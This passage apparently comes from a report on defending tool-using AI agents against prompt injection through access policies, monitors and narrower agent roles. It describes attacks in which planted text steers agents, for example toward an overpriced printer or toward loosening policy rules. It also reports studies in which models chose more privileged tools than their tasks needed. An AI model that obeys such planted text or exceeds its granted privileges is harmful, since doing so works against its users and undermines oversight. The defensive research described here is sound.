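Some attacks stay within the assignment. If a user asks an agent to buy a printer, a seller might plant text that persuades the agent to choose an overpriced model. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, because buying a printer is what the user asked for. Conseca also checks actions one at a time, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that hundreds of emails could flood an inbox even though each may be harmless, so a limit on totals is still useful.

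### Errors in the policy

A computer will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system for controlling tool calls, acknowledges that benchmark tests can't show that its rules cover every tool and workflow.

Language models make systematic mistakes when they write access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a model wrote rules directly, it dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that needed one and the status condition from 44% of the rules that needed one. In one kind of error, permission for "the assigned nurse" became permission for every nurse. A similar error could let the office agent email any customer when it should reply only to the one who wrote in, and so could allow the misdirected invoice.

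Conseca's own example contains an overly strict rule. The user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the policy allows only replies with "urgent" in the subject line. An agent answering a message titled "Server down" would have to change the subject or give up.

People can correct such mistakes if they see them, and a short written policy is easier to check than a statistical baseline. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes correcting a model's policies for ten tasks by hand and using a sample of them as examples for the rest. The paper still warns that some policies may be too strict and others too loose. Checking a few common policies is practical, but checking a new one for every request would take much of the time the agent saves.

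Models that judge actions directly also make errors. *SkillScope* (2026) checks whether an action uses more privilege than the task needs. It caught 93.1% of the excessive actions in its test, and 93.5% of its alerts were correct. The second figure would fall if excessive actions were rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

Honest agents exceed their assignments too. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, especially after a tool had failed. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training cut the rate of excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. The paper intends such training to supplement permission checks rather than replace them. If 0.79% of the large company's 100,000 daily sessions contained such an error, a perfect check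 would still raise 790 alerts a day without any attacker.

### Hostile text that reaches the judge

An attacker who can mislead an agent may also mislead the model that supervises it. Conseca reduces this risk by showing its policy writer only information the developers trust, such as the user's request, email addresses and file names. The check itself uses no language model, so hidden instructions can't influence it.

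With this protection, the policy writer can't work out which permissions the tasks in a manager's email will need, because it can't read the email. The developers may also trust too much data. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

Progent's policy writer can read untrusted text when updating a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could therefore loosen the rules. Progent's solver prevents this from going unnoticed, but a careless user can still approve the change. Shi and colleagues tested an attack designed to exploit such mistakes and found that Progent still substantially reduced the attack's success rate.

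### The cost of review

Suppose the large company's 100,000 daily sessions contain three tool calls each. If a model judges every call, it makes 300,000 judgements a day. If it instead writes one fixed policy per session, it writes 100,000 policies a day, and ordinary software checks the calls against them. Progent's updates add at least one model decision after each call, which brings the daily total to at least 400,000. On AgentDojo, those updates reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.5% to 1.0%.

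A company could save money by using a small model for the first check or by storing policies for common requests. A stored policy would need blanks for details such as the customer's address, or it would allow emails to the wrong person.

Human review is a bigger burden. On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed human approval. At that rate, if the smaller invented company's 1,000 daily sessions had three updates each, users would receive 180 approval requests a day. The person who gave the agent its task can usually answer quickly, as a bank's customer can say whether a purchase was genuine. Open-ended research would probably need more approvals than AgentDojo's tasks, many of which have clearly defined goals. Users who receive too many requests may stop reading them.

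### Giving agents narrower jobs

A company can also make behaviour more regular by splitting a general agent into several specialised ones. If invoice questions, meeting rooms and reports each had their own agent and account, the monitor could identify the task from the account, as pH did from the program's name, instead of guessing it from the request.

Narrower jobs also reduce what an attack can do. A room-booking agent without access to email or files can't send anyone an invoice. The invoice agent could have a reply tool that can send only to the customer who asked the question. The company could then prevent the invoice attack without detecting it.

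Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that existing access controls and anomaly detection may suit agents with limited purposes. The clinic agent that TraceAegis monitored is one such agent.

The company loses flexibility in return, because a user who wants to compare an invoice with a contract and then book a meeting about it now needs several agents. If a coordinating agent divides up the work, its behaviour varies with each request, and a hidden instruction might cause it to involve an agent with more powerful tools.

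Shi and colleagues built such a system, with a coordinator and six specialists for areas such as banking, travel and email. Before they added Progent, the system completed slightly fewer tasks than the single agents they tested, and slightly fewer attacks on it succeeded. They suggest that separating the agents made coordination harder but stopped some attacks from spreading. They then applied one policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. Separate policies would make more sense if the specialists had very different permissions.

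Open-ended research is hard to divide this way, because the user often can't tell in advance which sources or tools it will need. A company could let a research agent read widely but give it no way to send anything outside, including through web requests. The user would then have to send the results, and the agent couldn't do research that involves writing to people or filling in online forms.
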